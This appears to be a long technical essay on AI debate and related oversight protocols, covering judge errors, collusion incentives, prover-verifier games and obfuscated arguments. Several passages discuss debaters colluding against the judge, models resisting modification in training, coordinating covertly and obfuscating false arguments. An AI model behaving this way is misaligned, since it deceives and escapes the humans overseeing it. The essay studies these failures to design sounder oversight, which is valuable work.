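At equilibrium, debaters optimise for the judge's verdict rather than the truth, so the judge's mistakes matter, though random mistakes matter much less than systematic ones.

Suppose the judge reverses her verdict at random with probability e, whatever the debaters said. A debater that would have won with probability v now wins with probability

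(1 − e)v + e(1 − v) = e + (1 − 2e)v.

If e is below one half, 1 − 2e is positive, so the equilibria stay the same by the best-response test (with a = 1 − 2e and c = e). With e = 0.2 in the running example, A's payoffs change from 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9 to 0.68, 0.56, 0.38 and 0.74. A is still honest 75% of the time, but its win rate falls from 67.5% to 60.5%.

Noise does slow training. It multiplies the difference between any two strategies by 1 − 2e, so telling which is better takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many debates. That is nearly three times as many at e = 0.2 and 25 times at e = 0.4.

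The result also fails if a debater can influence e. A debater with only a 20% chance of winning would gain by confusing the judge until her decision is no better than a coin toss. Irving and colleagues expect losing debaters to take such gambles, as losing Go players do. They suggest that the judge could award a graded score instead of a win or a loss, so that gambles that make the average result worse would lower the debater's expected score.

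A judge's systematic errors can change the equilibrium. Suppose a question has one true and one false answer, and each debater picks one. If they pick the same answer, each wins half the time. If they differ, the one with the true answer wins with probability t. Giving the true answer is the dominant strategy if t is above one half, and giving the false answer is dominant if t is below one half. If a judge's prior beliefs reduce t from 60% to 45%, both debaters will give the false answer, and she will never hear the case against it.

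Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote among several judges as one remedy. Voting reduces noise but amplifies a bias that most of the judges share. With three judges voting independently, it raises t from 0.6 to about 0.65 but lowers t from 0.45 to about 0.43.

People do show such biases when they judge debates. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read a debate about a detective story, written by language models, and choose between two suspects. In most of the debates, one side used a style, such as jargon, wordiness or fallacious reasoning, meant to exploit a known bias. On average, this shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The styled side accused the real culprit in half of these debates and an innocent suspect in the other half.

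Ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect, because the researchers kept only debates in which the style had already swayed at least one of six language models and put none of them off. Only one side used the style in each debate, but trained debaters would both use it if it worked. The style would then change the equilibrium answer only if it helped false answers more than true ones.

The same judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Randomising the speaking order would stop it from favouring either side, but the average of the two figures is 52%, barely better than chance. The study used only four stories, and each story had a fixed speaking order, so part of the gap may be due to differences between the stories.

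A designer who doesn't know where the judge's errors lie can still allow for them. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small share ε of questions. Its protocol lets B overwrite the judge's answers on any set of questions up to that share. If both debaters have unlimited ability, A can win only with an argument that survives every such set of errors, so A cannot defend a true claim that depends on a few judgments B can overwrite. It is also hard to decide which questions ε should be measured over, because a judge who is wrong on 1% of everyday questions may be wrong on most of the strange ones that debaters steer her towards.

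### When the judge cannot hear everything

Even an unbiased judge may run out of time. Kovařík and Carey study this in a model they call feature debate. The world is an endless list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, and the question asks for the value of some function f of these features, which is also between 0 and 1. The debaters know every feature. They simultaneously give answers a₁ and a₂, and then take turns revealing features until each has revealed N. The model leaves out lies about features, because the judge could check one and penalise the liar. She starts with accurate probabilities, updates them as she hears each feature, and ends with an estimate f̂. The first debater's payoff is

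|f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|,

and the second's is the negative of this, so each wants the estimate to end up close to its own answer and far from its opponent's. A debate is truth-promoting if every equilibrium leads to the true answer, and ε-truth-promoting if the error is never more than ε.

After both debaters answer, the one with the higher answer tries to raise the estimate and the other tries to lower it. Whoever speaks last may have an advantage, so the two speaking orders can produce different estimates. Kovařík and Carey prove that if the order is random, the optimal answers are exactly those between the two estimates. The worst-case error is therefore the distance from the truth to the farther estimate.

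If f depends on at most N features, either debater can reveal all of them alone, so the debate promotes truth. With one more feature, it can fail. Kovařík and Carey use questions of the form "Do all of these features equal 1?" Suppose there are two features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and both are 1, so the true answer is 1. Each debater may reveal one feature. The judge's estimate starts at ¼. The debater trying to raise it reveals one of the 1s, which brings the estimate to ½. The other debater reveals something irrelevant, which leaves the estimate at ½. The result is the same in either order, so the only optimal answer is ½, and a debater that gives the true answer loses to one that says ½. With ten such features and three turns each, the equilibrium answer is 1/128.

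These questions are unfair because a debater must reveal every feature to prove "yes" but only a single 0 to prove "no". In the protocol of Irving and colleagues, A could claim that all ten features equal 1, and B would lose unless it could name one that didn't. Kovařík and Carey think that high-level claims like this may be critical to debate's success, but their model leaves them out. They also describe questions on which a dishonest debater can stall by revealing an apparent problem that its opponent needs several turns to explain away.

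They suggest checking whether the order of speaking changes the payoffs. The worst-case error is at least half the gap between the two estimates, but a small gap doesn't mean the error is small. In the two-feature example, order makes no difference and the answer is still wrong by ½.

Debate does better when the features are independent pieces of evidence about some hidden fact. Each piece then multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, whatever else the judge has heard. Each debater's best strategy is to reveal its N strongest pieces, so the order doesn't matter and there is only one equilibrium answer. Suppose the judge starts at even odds, ten facts each double the odds of "yes", and one fact divides them by eight. All the evidence gives odds of 128 to 1, a probability of about 99%. But if each side may reveal only one fact, the odds end at 2 to 8 and the equilibrium answer is 20%, so the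 judge favors the wrong side even though both debaters told the truth. The answer rises to 50% with three facts each, 80% with five and 99% with ten.

Kovařík and Carey propose modelling a biased judge as one who begins with the wrong probabilities. In the same example, if she starts at 1,000 to 1 against "yes" instead of even odds, she gives "yes" only an 11% probability after hearing all eleven facts. Conclusive evidence would correct her, unless she had ruled out the truth from the start.

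Kovařík and Carey also consider a judge who can take in only a little from each statement. Every statement reveals one binary digit of a feature, which halves the range where that feature can lie. For their guarantee, later features must matter less, so that changing feature i by some amount changes f by at most L/2ⁱ times that amount. Either debater can then limit the error alone by revealing the most digits of the first feature, fewer of the second, and so on. After N = 1 + 2 + … + n statements each, the error is at most

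L(n + 2)/2ⁿ⁺¹.

With L = 1, this is 0.11 after 15 statements each and 0.006 after 55. Kovařík and Carey's headline bound is L/2^⌊√N⌋, where ⌊√N⌋ is √N rounded down. For short debates, this bound is tighter than their derivation supports. With one statement each, it is L/2, while the derivation gives 3L/4.

### Opposed advocates in economics

Economists were studying rival advocates decades before AI debate. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between parties who can supply verifiable information brings out everything relevant. They found that a sophisticated, well-informed decision-maker may not need competition. For example, suppose sellers can prove the quality of their products. If buyers assume the worst whenever a seller offers no proof, every seller except the one with the worst product has a reason to offer it.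 Competition is generally not enough to protect a decision-maker who lacks this scepticism or is poorly informed. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even eliminate the need for scepticism and prior knowledge.

This supports the choice of a zero-sum game for debate. The judge in a feature debate is unsophisticated in this sense because she ignores that debaters choose what to reveal, but she still reaches the truth if they have enough turns. Scepticism helps when they have too few. In the two-feature example, the debater trying to lower the estimate would have revealed a 0 if there had been one. A judge who understands this can infer from its irrelevant remark that both features equal 1, though her inference depends on that debater's knowledge and skill.

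Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared an arbitrator who hears two opposed parties with one who investigates alone. He found the adversarial procedure strictly better, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. Its advantage comes from the burden of proof, which lets the arbitrator learn from a contest that looks inconclusive. Suppose A would have proof 90% of the time when right, and B 50% of the time. If both were equally likely to be right beforehand and neither produces proof, B is now five times as likely to be right as A, so the arbitrator should put the burden on A. In the 1996 working paper, Shin traces the advantage to increasing returns, because each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the last, which isn't true of the investigating arbitrator's own information.

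All these models rely on evidence that the judge can verify. If debaters can say anything without penalty and the judge can't check it, a competitive debate can have what economists call a babbling equilibrium, in which the statements carry no information. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) uses this to explain why debaters trained to persuade may tell the judge nothing useful. Irving and colleagues likewise warn that debating how a coin landed is useless if nobody reveals the coin.

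A judge can also improve the outcome by choosing her rule in advance, as a Stackelberg leader. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) imagines a politician who wants to know whether rises in the minimum wage have more often accompanied higher or lower productivity. Two economists with opposite aims know every case, but she has time to check only four examples from each. One side has 32 examples and the other has 8, so both can supply four, and she can't learn which side has more from whether they do. In one of the paper's methods, she announces a random ranking of all possible submissions and favours whoever submits the higher-ranked one. Four examples can be chosen from 32 in 35,960 ways but from 8 in only 70, so the economist with fewer examples wins about 0.2% of the time.

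The ranking in this example would have to cover about 65 million possible submissions. Heckett and Conitzer also prove that deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete, so probably no efficient general method can find one. More fundamentally, the ranking identifies the side with more examples to choose from, which helps the politician only because that is what she wants to know. If a false claim has more supporting examples than a true one, the same rule will usually pick the false claim.

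## What happens to debate and proof games when payoffs are not exactly opposed?

When one debater's gain is the other's loss, each has a reason to expose any flaw it finds in the other's answer. Someone chairing a discussion between people might instead penalise both speakers for leaving everyone confused, or reward both for making good proposals. Such rules may well improve human discussions, but in AI debate they can remove a debater's reason to criticise.

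### An inconclusive debate

Suppose A's answer has a flaw that B has noticed but that is hard to explain. If B raises it, the judge follows the objection with probability 0.4 and B wins. Otherwise the debate is inconclusive. If B stays silent, it wins with probability 0.2 and A wins with probability 0.8. A win pays 1 and a loss pays 0, so B's choice depends on what an inconclusive debate pays:

| Inconclusive debate pays each side | B's payoff from raising the flaw | B's payoff from silence |
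|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| −1 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

Only the first row is a constant-sum debate. In the last row, B stays silent, so the judge never hears about the flaw. The penalty also gives A more reason to choose a flawed answer, because A's expected payoff from giving it rises from 0.3 in the first row to 0.8 in the last. Under the penalty, B objects only if the judge would follow the objection more than 60% of the time, so A can protect a bad answer by making it complicated enough that the judge would follow the objection less often than that.

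Rewarding both debaters for good proposals can have the same effect. If each debater gets a payoff of 1 whenever the judge finds no fault with either answer, neither can do better than staying silent. Even if the changed game passes the best-response test, the equivalent zero-sum game has the same incentive to stay silent.

But the penalty for inconclusive debates can deter spurious objections. Suppose B has found no real flaw and can only raise a spurious objection, which leaves the debate inconclusive with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses it. If an inconclusive debate pays 0.5, the spurious objection is worth 0.3 and silence only 0.2, so B raises the objection. If an inconclusive debate pays nothing, B drops the spurious objection but still raises a real one when it has one. Any payoff between −⅓ and ⅓ has the same effect in this example, so departing from the constant sum works better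 here than splitting the point.

The designer could instead keep the payoffs opposed and award every inconclusive debate to A. B would again raise only the real flaw, but A would now gain by confusing the judge. Penalising both sides discourages either from confusing the judge. Strict opposition is safer if the designer doesn't know the probabilities, because a penalty that is slightly too large silences B altogether.

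### What two debaters might both want

Rewarding both debaters for an accurate verdict seems closer to the intended objective than rewarding the winner, but it requires knowing the correct answers. Without them, the designer would have to reward verdicts the judge believes are accurate, and both debaters would then gain by agreeing on an answer the judge finds convincing.

Joint rewards can cause trouble even when the designer has the correct answers. Anil and colleagues trained a small network, the verifier, to identify the colour of a plus sign hidden in a 10 × 10 image. The verifier could see only part of the image, and a second network, the prover, indicated where to look. In one version, the prover was rewarded when the verifier's verdict was correct. In the other, it was rewarded when the verdict was one fixed colour, whether or not that was correct. The researchers then froze each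 verifier and optimised a prover to get that fixed verdict every time.

The verifier trained with a helpful partner accepted every false claim, scoring 0. The one trained with a partisan scored 1.0 against the new prover, and 0.99 when the researchers optimised the messages directly. They call this measure precision, but it must be the share of false claims rejected, because a verifier that accepts all true claims, as both did, cannot have zero precision. The helpful partner had never sent a misleading message, so its verifier had never needed to learn to check messages. The networks and the task were tiny, but the same could happen to any judge who learns only from debaters who share her goal.

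Debaters might also care about more than the current debate. Suppose both answers contain a flaw. If both debaters expose the flaw in the other's answer, or neither does, each wins half the time. If only one does, that debater wins 70% of the time. Exposing the flaw is the dominant strategy in a single debate. Over many debates, the two could come to a tacit agreement that each stays silent as long as the other does.

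If they care only about winning, they gain nothing from this agreement, because there is still exactly one win to share in each debate. But suppose each also gets a benefit of 0.05 when neither criticises the other. Silence now pays 0.55 per debate. A debater that breaks the agreement gets 0.7 once and 0.5 from then on. If it values each debate at δ times the one before, silence is at least as good when

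0.55 ≥ 0.7(1 − δ) + 0.5δ, so δ ≥ 0.75.

Without the benefit, the condition for collusion is δ ≥ 1, which no debater that discounts the future can meet. A benefit of only 0.01 lowers the threshold to 0.95. Patient debaters can therefore collude with only a small shared interest, but a debater that cares only about the current debate will not collude in this way.

Training itself could give debaters a shared interest. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in its research agenda that a model that knows it is in training may want to avoid modification, and asks how this would change the debate game. Two debaters that want to avoid modification could both prefer debates that reveal little about either of them.

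Models can also learn different proxies for winning, because training cannot distinguish between signals that always coincide during training. Debater A might learn to value the verdict the judge announces, and debater B the verdict the computer records. If they persuaded the judge to announce that A won but record that B won, both would count it as a win.

Different beliefs can have the same effect even when the payoffs are exactly opposed. If each debater expects a confusing argument to give it a 70% chance of winning, both welcome the confusion, although their true chances add up to only 100%.

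Using two copies of one model as the debaters removes most differences in beliefs and aims and matches them in skill, though equal skill does not guarantee a fair contest, since some false claims are easier to defend than to refute. But copies may find it easier to collude. If each copy expects the other to make the same choice, it stays silent even in a single debate, because its payoff is 0.55 when both stay silent and 0.5 when both criticize.

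AISI also suggests that models might show each other their code or reasoning, which would let them make more credible commitments than people can. They might also coordinate without communicating, in ways that human overseers would not recognise. Some safety proposals rely on independent models monitoring one another, and the agenda's open problems include what "independent" has to mean for these proposals to work.

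Opposed payoffs therefore solve only part of the designer's problem. They discourage two debaters from jointly persuading the judge to reward both, provided the debaters want only to win and act only through their arguments. Any powerful system also needs safeguards against acting outside its task, and relying on the opposing debater to provide them would be risky.

### Ties between winning strategies

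Exact opposition can also leave a debater with several equally good strategies. Suppose a company asks which supplier to use, and two are equally good. A debater wins just as often with either recommendation, so a slight preference for one of them would determine its answer every time. Holland and colleagues (September 2026) make the general point that a second aim can decide among strategies that win equally often.

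A second aim breaks some ties more easily than others. In the running example, honest and deceptive arguments are tied at equilibrium. If A also gets a bonus of 0.08 for deceiving, A is still honest 75% of the time because B's payoffs haven't changed, but B checks 47.5% of the time instead of 37.5%. In the supplier example, B has no comparable response, because neither recommendation is easier to attack. A second aim is therefore most likely to decide the outcome when the choice doesn't affect the opponent's chances.

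### Several misaligned advisers

Exactly opposed payoffs may also be impossible to arrange when the models belong to different companies with their own aims. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a user can do well without such payoffs. In its model, k AI advisers have information relevant to a user's decision. Each first commits to a rule for conversing with her, much as a company fixes a model's weights before releasing it. The user sees these rules, then chooses how to question the advisers and what action to take. This is a Stackelberg game with several leaders and one follower. The advisers' payoffs depend on her action rather than on whether she declares them winners.

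Let u(a, y) be the user's payoff from action a when the state of the world is y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be adviser i's. The main condition is that there are weights wᵢ, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c for which

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and state. In other words, some weighted average of the advisers' payoffs must be within ε of the user's payoff, apart from a constant. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the advisers' payoffs.

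Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose AI advisers each favour one company's drugs. Suppose there are three drugs from three companies, and each adviser's payoff is the benefit to the patient plus 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its company's drug. The three payoffs average to the benefit plus 0.1, whichever drug she prescribes. Setting c = −0.1 leaves only the benefit, which is the doctor's own payoff, so ε is zero even though no single adviser has that payoff. If the third company offers no adviser, the best weighted average adds 0.15 to the benefit for two of the drugs and nothing for the third, so ε rises to 0.075.

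Only the parts of the advisers' payoffs that conflict with the doctor's aim have to cancel. The payoffs can otherwise agree, as they do here, since all three want the patient to recover. The condition fails if all the advisers share a bias. For example, if each adviser values a subscription to its industry's services 0.2 more than the user does, then so does every weighted average of their payoffs, and ε is at least 0.1.

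Three theorems follow from the condition, and the first has the simplest proof. Suppose a single well-meaning adviser could teach the user exactly which action is best for her. At equilibrium, no adviser gains by switching to that adviser's conversation rule. If one did switch, the user would take her best action, whichever adviser it was. So the weighted average of the advisers' payoffs is at least as high at equilibrium as it would be if she took her best action. That average is always within ε of her own payoff (ignoring the constant), so at every Nash equilibrium she gets at least

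(payoff with a perfectly aligned adviser) − 2ε.

In the example with two advisers and three drugs, the doctor loses at most 0.15.

The second theorem covers a user who can learn only roughly how good each action is. She honestly reports her current estimates in each round, then chooses an action at random with probability proportional to e^(λ × estimated payoff), so better actions are more likely. Randomising lowers her expected payoff by at most log(number of actions)/λ. It makes the theorem possible because it ensures that small differences in what she learns from different advisers cause only small differences in what she does. The theorem also requires her information and the advisers' to be substitutes, which roughly means that each is less useful to someone who already has the other.

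This theorem shows that the first result does not depend on perfect learning, but its bound is too loose to be a practical guarantee. With two actions and a 1% chance of failure, the guaranteed error in each estimate falls to 0.05 only after about 4 × 10¹⁶ rounds of conversation.

In the third theorem, the user tests all the advisers and then deals only with the one that serves her best. She again loses at most 2ε relative to an aligned adviser, and the theorem needs no condition on the information. If she lost more than this, any adviser could offer the aligned rule and she would choose it. The weighted-average argument shows that at least one adviser would gain by doing so. This version seems the closest to practice, since a company might well test several models and contract for one.

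Consulting several advisers is not enough unless they compete. Collina and colleagues show this with the example of a trial. The defendant is guilty with probability ⅔, and a right verdict is worth 2 to the judge and a wrong one 1. The prosecutor gets 2 for convicting the guilty, 1 for convicting the innocent and 0 for an acquittal. The defence lawyer gets 2 for acquitting the innocent, 1 for acquitting the guilty and 0 for a conviction. The two lawyers' payoffs always add up to the judge's, so the condition holds exactly.

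Suppose the prosecutor and the defence lawyer each plan as if the other didn't exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer always says "innocent" when the defendant is innocent, and says it half the time when the defendant is guilty. When the judge hears "innocent", she finds guilt and innocence equally likely and acquits, because she is assumed to break ties that way. Her average payoff is 5/3, the same as if she convicted everyone without listening.

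A prosecutor who knows the defence lawyer's plan can raise his average payoff from ⅔ to 4/3 by telling the truth, and the judge then gets 2, her maximum. The guarantee therefore depends on advisers who anticipate one another.

The condition also gives some protection against collusion. When ε is zero, a weighted average of the advisers' payoffs moves exactly with the user's, so any agreement that hurts the user must also hurt at least one adviser with a positive weight. By contrast, the debaters who agreed to stay silent both gained at the judge's expense.

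To see whether real models might meet the condition, the researchers gave a language model 100 rewordings of the same instruction and had it score 1,000 ethical scenarios under each. In matching the model's scores under the original wording, the best weighted combination had about half the mean squared error of the best single rewording. When the target was people's average film ratings, the error fell by 71% to 75%, depending on whether the weights had to add up to 1. On American opinion polls, combinations of nine language models also matched individual people's answers better than the best single model did.

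These results support the idea that a mixture can be closer to the user's preferences than any of its members, but the theorems depend on the largest error over all actions and states, and the experiments measured average error. The theorems also require that the right weights exist, although the user does not have to know them. The film ratings count against one reason for expecting this condition to hold, which is that errors should cancel in a simple average if every developer aims at the user's preferences and misses at random. For films, the simple average did worse than the best single rewording, which suggests that the rewordings shared errors.

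Collina and colleagues also computed equilibria for small versions of the game in which the user picks one adviser, with up to six advisers and one message each. The user's payoff never fell below the theoretical bound and sometimes equalled it. In most cases, adding a second adviser raised this payoff substantially. The calculations don't show that companies or trained models would reach an equilibrium. The theorems also assume that the user draws correct conclusions from everything she hears and that advisers keep to their rules. The researchers note that models that change over time may need a theory that doesn't assume advisers are committed to their rules.

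### When the verifier is also a player

Opposed payoffs are also unnecessary with a single adviser, if whoever checks its claims can choose how to check them. In the prover-verifier games of Anil and colleagues, the prover is rewarded when the verifier answers "yes", and the verifier is rewarded for answering correctly. Their payoffs align when the correct answer is "yes" and conflict when it is "no". The aim is a proof system that is complete, meaning some prover can get every true claim accepted, and sound, meaning no prover can get a false claim accepted.

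Whether equilibrium produces such a system depends on the order of play. Choosing a strategy here means fixing a network's weights, and the problem is the particular claim to check. The eight possible orders fall into four groups:

| Order of play | Is every complete and sound system an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier chooses first, before seeing the problem (two orders) | Yes | Yes |
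| Both choose at once, before seeing the problem | Yes | No |
| Prover chooses first, then verifier, then both see the problem | No | No |
| Verifier sees the problem before choosing (four orders) | No | No |

When the verifier leads, it can commit to a sound check, and the prover's best response is to supply valid proofs of true claims. If the verifier committed to anything worse, it could do better by switching to the sound check. This holds whether the prover sees the problem before or after choosing its strategy.

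When the prover and verifier choose their strategies simultaneously, a sound proof system is still an equilibrium. There is also a babbling equilibrium, in which the prover sends meaningless messages and the verifier ignores them, because neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

When the prover leads, it does best by revealing nothing. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier gives to "yes". Suppose half the claims are true and the verifier can't tell which without help. If the verifier responds optimally to the prover's messages, its probabilities average 0.5, whatever those messages are. Lowering the probability from 0.5 increases the loss more than raising it by the same amount reduces the loss, so the prover prefers 0.5 every time. In the model of Collina and colleagues, the advisers also lead, and the user avoids this problem only because the advisers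 compete. With one adviser, the model's condition requires that adviser to be aligned.

If the verifier sees the problem before choosing its strategy, in theory it can choose to always give the correct answer to that one problem, so it never has to learn to check anything.

The favourable result for a leading verifier assumes that an error-free check exists. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) prove that the result can fail without this assumption. They call a proof system valid if its completeness error (the largest chance of rejecting a true claim) and its soundness error (the largest chance of accepting a false one) add up to less than 1. Such a system can be useful even if the errors are large. For example, if a check accepts all true claims and at most ⅝ of attempts to prove a false one, a verifier that requires ten independent successes will accept a false claim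 less than 1% of the time.

In their counterexample, a valid system exists, but being an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for validity. This is because the verifier is trained on its average loss, so it can get rare cases wrong in order to get common ones right. For instance, if 97% of claims are true, a verifier that accepts everything is right 97% of the time but accepts every false claim.

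Hammond and Adam-Day therefore base the payoffs on the worst cases. If C is the completeness error and S the soundness error, the verifier minimises C + S and the prover minimises C − S. Both gain when true claims are accepted, so their interests conflict only over false ones. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that, with these payoffs, a system is valid exactly when it is an approximate equilibrium with the verifier leading. However, they set the tolerances so that any total error below 1 counts as close enough for the verifier. The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the worst cases or reach the equilibrium.

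A verifier that receives one message and never accepts a false claim can check only problems in NP. If the verifier can ask random questions over many rounds and tolerate some error, one prover is enough for it to check any problem in PSPACE, the same class as debate with two opponents.

Two provers with identical payoffs can prove even more, as long as they cannot communicate during questioning. They can prove claims in NEXP, the class of problems whose proofs may be exponentially long. The verifier can question them separately and check their answers against each other. This protects the verifier even if the provers have the same interests and agree on a strategy beforehand, but the designer must keep them apart during questioning, which may be difficult if models can pass hidden signals.

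When the verifier is a player, its payoff depends on giving the correct answer, so the designer needs correct answers to at least some problems to train it. Debate was designed to avoid this requirement. Hammond and Adam-Day assume a set of labelled examples and hope that the verifier's way of checking carries over to new problems.

The experiments tested several protocols on short Python programs, half of which contained a subtle bug. GPT-4o played the provers, and the weaker GPT-4o-mini played the verifier. Every protocol did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone. Accuracy improved most, by around 11%, when the verifier questioned either one prover or two allied provers. The protocol with two allied provers also had the fewest programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts.

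Part of this ranking came from the training method. It kept only the examples that the verifier had judged correctly, which made a verifier that already tended to reject programs accept even fewer, both alone and in debate. When the researchers replaced some of the verifier's guesses with the correct answers, it became much more accurate working alone, and debate was particularly effective at reducing the number of programs that the verifier always misjudged. The experiment therefore shows that provers without opposed interests can help a weaker verifier, but not that they help more than debaters do.

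## What can be guaranteed when debaters have limited computing power?

In theory, debate can settle every question in PSPACE, but the proof assumes that a debater finds any flaw in its opponent's argument. Real models have limited computing power, so they may be unable to find a flaw even when they would gain by exposing it.

### Obfuscated arguments

In the debate about how many primes there are up to 16, B won because it could count the primes in each half and see which of A's numbers was false. Suppose the question is instead whether a 617-digit number is prime, and the number is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a standard test that quickly shows the number is not prime, without revealing its factors. A claims that it is prime anyway, divides the possible factors into two ranges, and claims that neither range contains a factor. B knows that one of these claims is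 false, but it would have to factor the number to tell which, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently on an ordinary computer. A then halves whichever range B picks and makes the same claims about the halves, and this repeats, so B has to guess right about a thousand times in a row.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), call arguments like this obfuscated. A few of the steps are false, and both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows where the mistake is. Barnes and Christiano doubted that the factoring example would fool a judge, because B could explain that factoring is hard, so failing to find a factor proves little. They were more worried by debates between people about physics problems, such as a ball on a string or a train on a circular track. For every physics question they were studying, it seemed possible to build an obfuscated argument for the wrong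 answer that looked like an honest one.

The dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues that the sub-claim is true and implies the answer, then defends the sub-claim in the same way. After many repetitions, it either is defending something true or has assumed enough falsehoods to support almost any conclusion. It never needs to know which of its sub-claims are false, so an opponent of equal skill may not know either.

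Honest arguments can look much the same. Barnes and Christiano give two examples that each had around 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out. The largest disagreement over a final step was whether it was almost certain or 96% likely, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater.

A judge cannot solve this by changing the burden of proof. If she accepts every argument in which B fails to point to a mistake, long false arguments win. If she rejects an argument whenever B insists that it contains a mistake somewhere, a dishonest B can defeat long true arguments.

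The payoffs are still exactly opposed. B would win by pointing to the false step, so it has the right incentive, but it cannot carry out the strategy that the theorem assumes. Suppose each claim splits into ten sub-claims, one of them false, and the debate lasts six rounds. If B can only guess, it reaches the false step once in a million debates. An honest A always wins, and a lying A loses one debate in a million. Honesty is still the better strategy for A, but it would take about a million training debates for a single lie to fail. If the true answer were even slightly harder to argue for, lying would win more often than honesty.

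Barnes and Christiano conclude that a designer can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. Such an argument is either short enough to check in full or robust enough that its conclusion is false only if many of its steps are false. They expect this requirement to exclude many important decisions. An expert can be justifiably 90% sure of something for reasons she learned from experience and couldn't break down into steps a layperson could check.

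### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, require arguments that are short enough to check in full. Their basic rules are:

1. Everyone has the question and a procedure for answering it. Some steps of the procedure call for a human judgement.
2. A carries out the procedure and writes down every step.
3. B points to one step that it claims is wrong.
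4. The judge checks only that step. B wins if it is wrong, and A wins if it is right.

The name refers to the small amount of work required of both the honest debater and the judge. If the procedure takes T steps, an honest debater's work is proportional to T log T, and the number of human judgements the judge needs does not grow with T. Obfuscation fails because B can redo each step until it finds the wrong one. In the factoring example, A would have to write down every possible factor it had ruled out, and no computer could produce a list that long.

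The debater on the side of the truth is guaranteed to win by playing honestly, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. No strategy can do better than that, so honest play is a dominant strategy for that debater.

Human judgement varies, however, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version for noisy judgements. At each step that needs human judgement, A states the probability that a person would answer yes. The debaters then draw a random number together to choose the answer, so that neither can steer it. B can stop the debate at any step where it thinks A's probability is wrong, and the judge then polls people on that step. The paper's example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. If A says there is a ¾ chance that a person would find a clear flaw in a study and B objects, A wins when the share of raters who find one is close enough to ¾.

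A long procedure can turn many tiny errors in these probabilities into a large error in the answer. The theorem therefore assumes that if the probability of every human answer changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer changes by at most Kδ. The honest side then wins at least three fifths of debates, so the designer can repeat the debate and take the majority result. The number of human judgements is proportional to K² and does not grow with the length of the procedure. But even when K is 1, as when the final answer repeats one human judgement, the protocol as written polls about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. A practical version could probably use far fewer.

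A can propose the procedure for answering the question, so the designer need not supply one. A then justifies the procedure and defends the justification step by step. By the theorem, if people could verify a solution through very long reflection, a judge can verify it with a fixed number of human judgements. The judge takes part only in training. Afterwards, the designer trusts A's output unless B points to a flaw.

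The main limitation is that A has to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* compares this to requiring a programmer to document how and why every piece of code in a large program works each time they submit a change. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a model may reach an answer through a short calculation whose human-readable version is far too long to produce. The debaters must also be able to predict accurately what people would say about any step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too much to assume.

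### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

Prover-estimator debate, published in 2025, goes back to splitting claims into sub-claims so that A doesn't have to write everything out. B now only has to estimate how likely each sub-claim is to be true, instead of finding the false one.

1. A, the prover, answers the question yes or no. B, the estimator, gives the probability that the answer is yes. A computer draws an answer using B's probability, and A gets a small payoff if it matches A's own.
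2. A says whether B's probability for the claim is too high, too low or about right, and then splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. B gives probabilities for every combination of answers to the sub-claims. If these imply a higher or lower probability for the claim than B gave before, A gains in proportion to the gap if it named the right direction in step 2 and loses the same amount if it named the wrong one.
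4. A chooses a sub-claim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for it.
5. In the last round, a human judgement replaces B's probabilities.

The game is zero-sum.

Suppose A obfuscates by splitting a false claim into ten sub-claims that would all have to be true. One of them is false, and neither debater knows which. B gives the original claim a probability of zero and each sub-claim a probability of 90%. These estimates are consistent, because B expects exactly one sub-claim to be false, so A gains nothing in step 3. A then has to pick a sub-claim and bet against B's 90%. If it picks one at random and says the estimate is too low, it gains 0.1 when the sub-claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Its average gain is

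0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

A could benefit from knowing which sub-claim was false. But the theorem allows B to use A's abilities, so B could use this knowledge in its estimates too.

B can use the same estimates dishonestly against a true argument. Suppose all ten sub-claims are true, but B again gives the original claim a probability of zero and each sub-claim 90%. B's estimate for the original claim is wrong by 1, but A gains only 0.1 by showing that a sub-claim is true. The protocol therefore depends on how much small errors in the sub-claims can affect the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, even if the errors are correlated. For ten sub-claims that must all be true, ρ is 10, because if each is wrong 10% of the time and no two are wrong at once, the conclusion is wrong every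 time.

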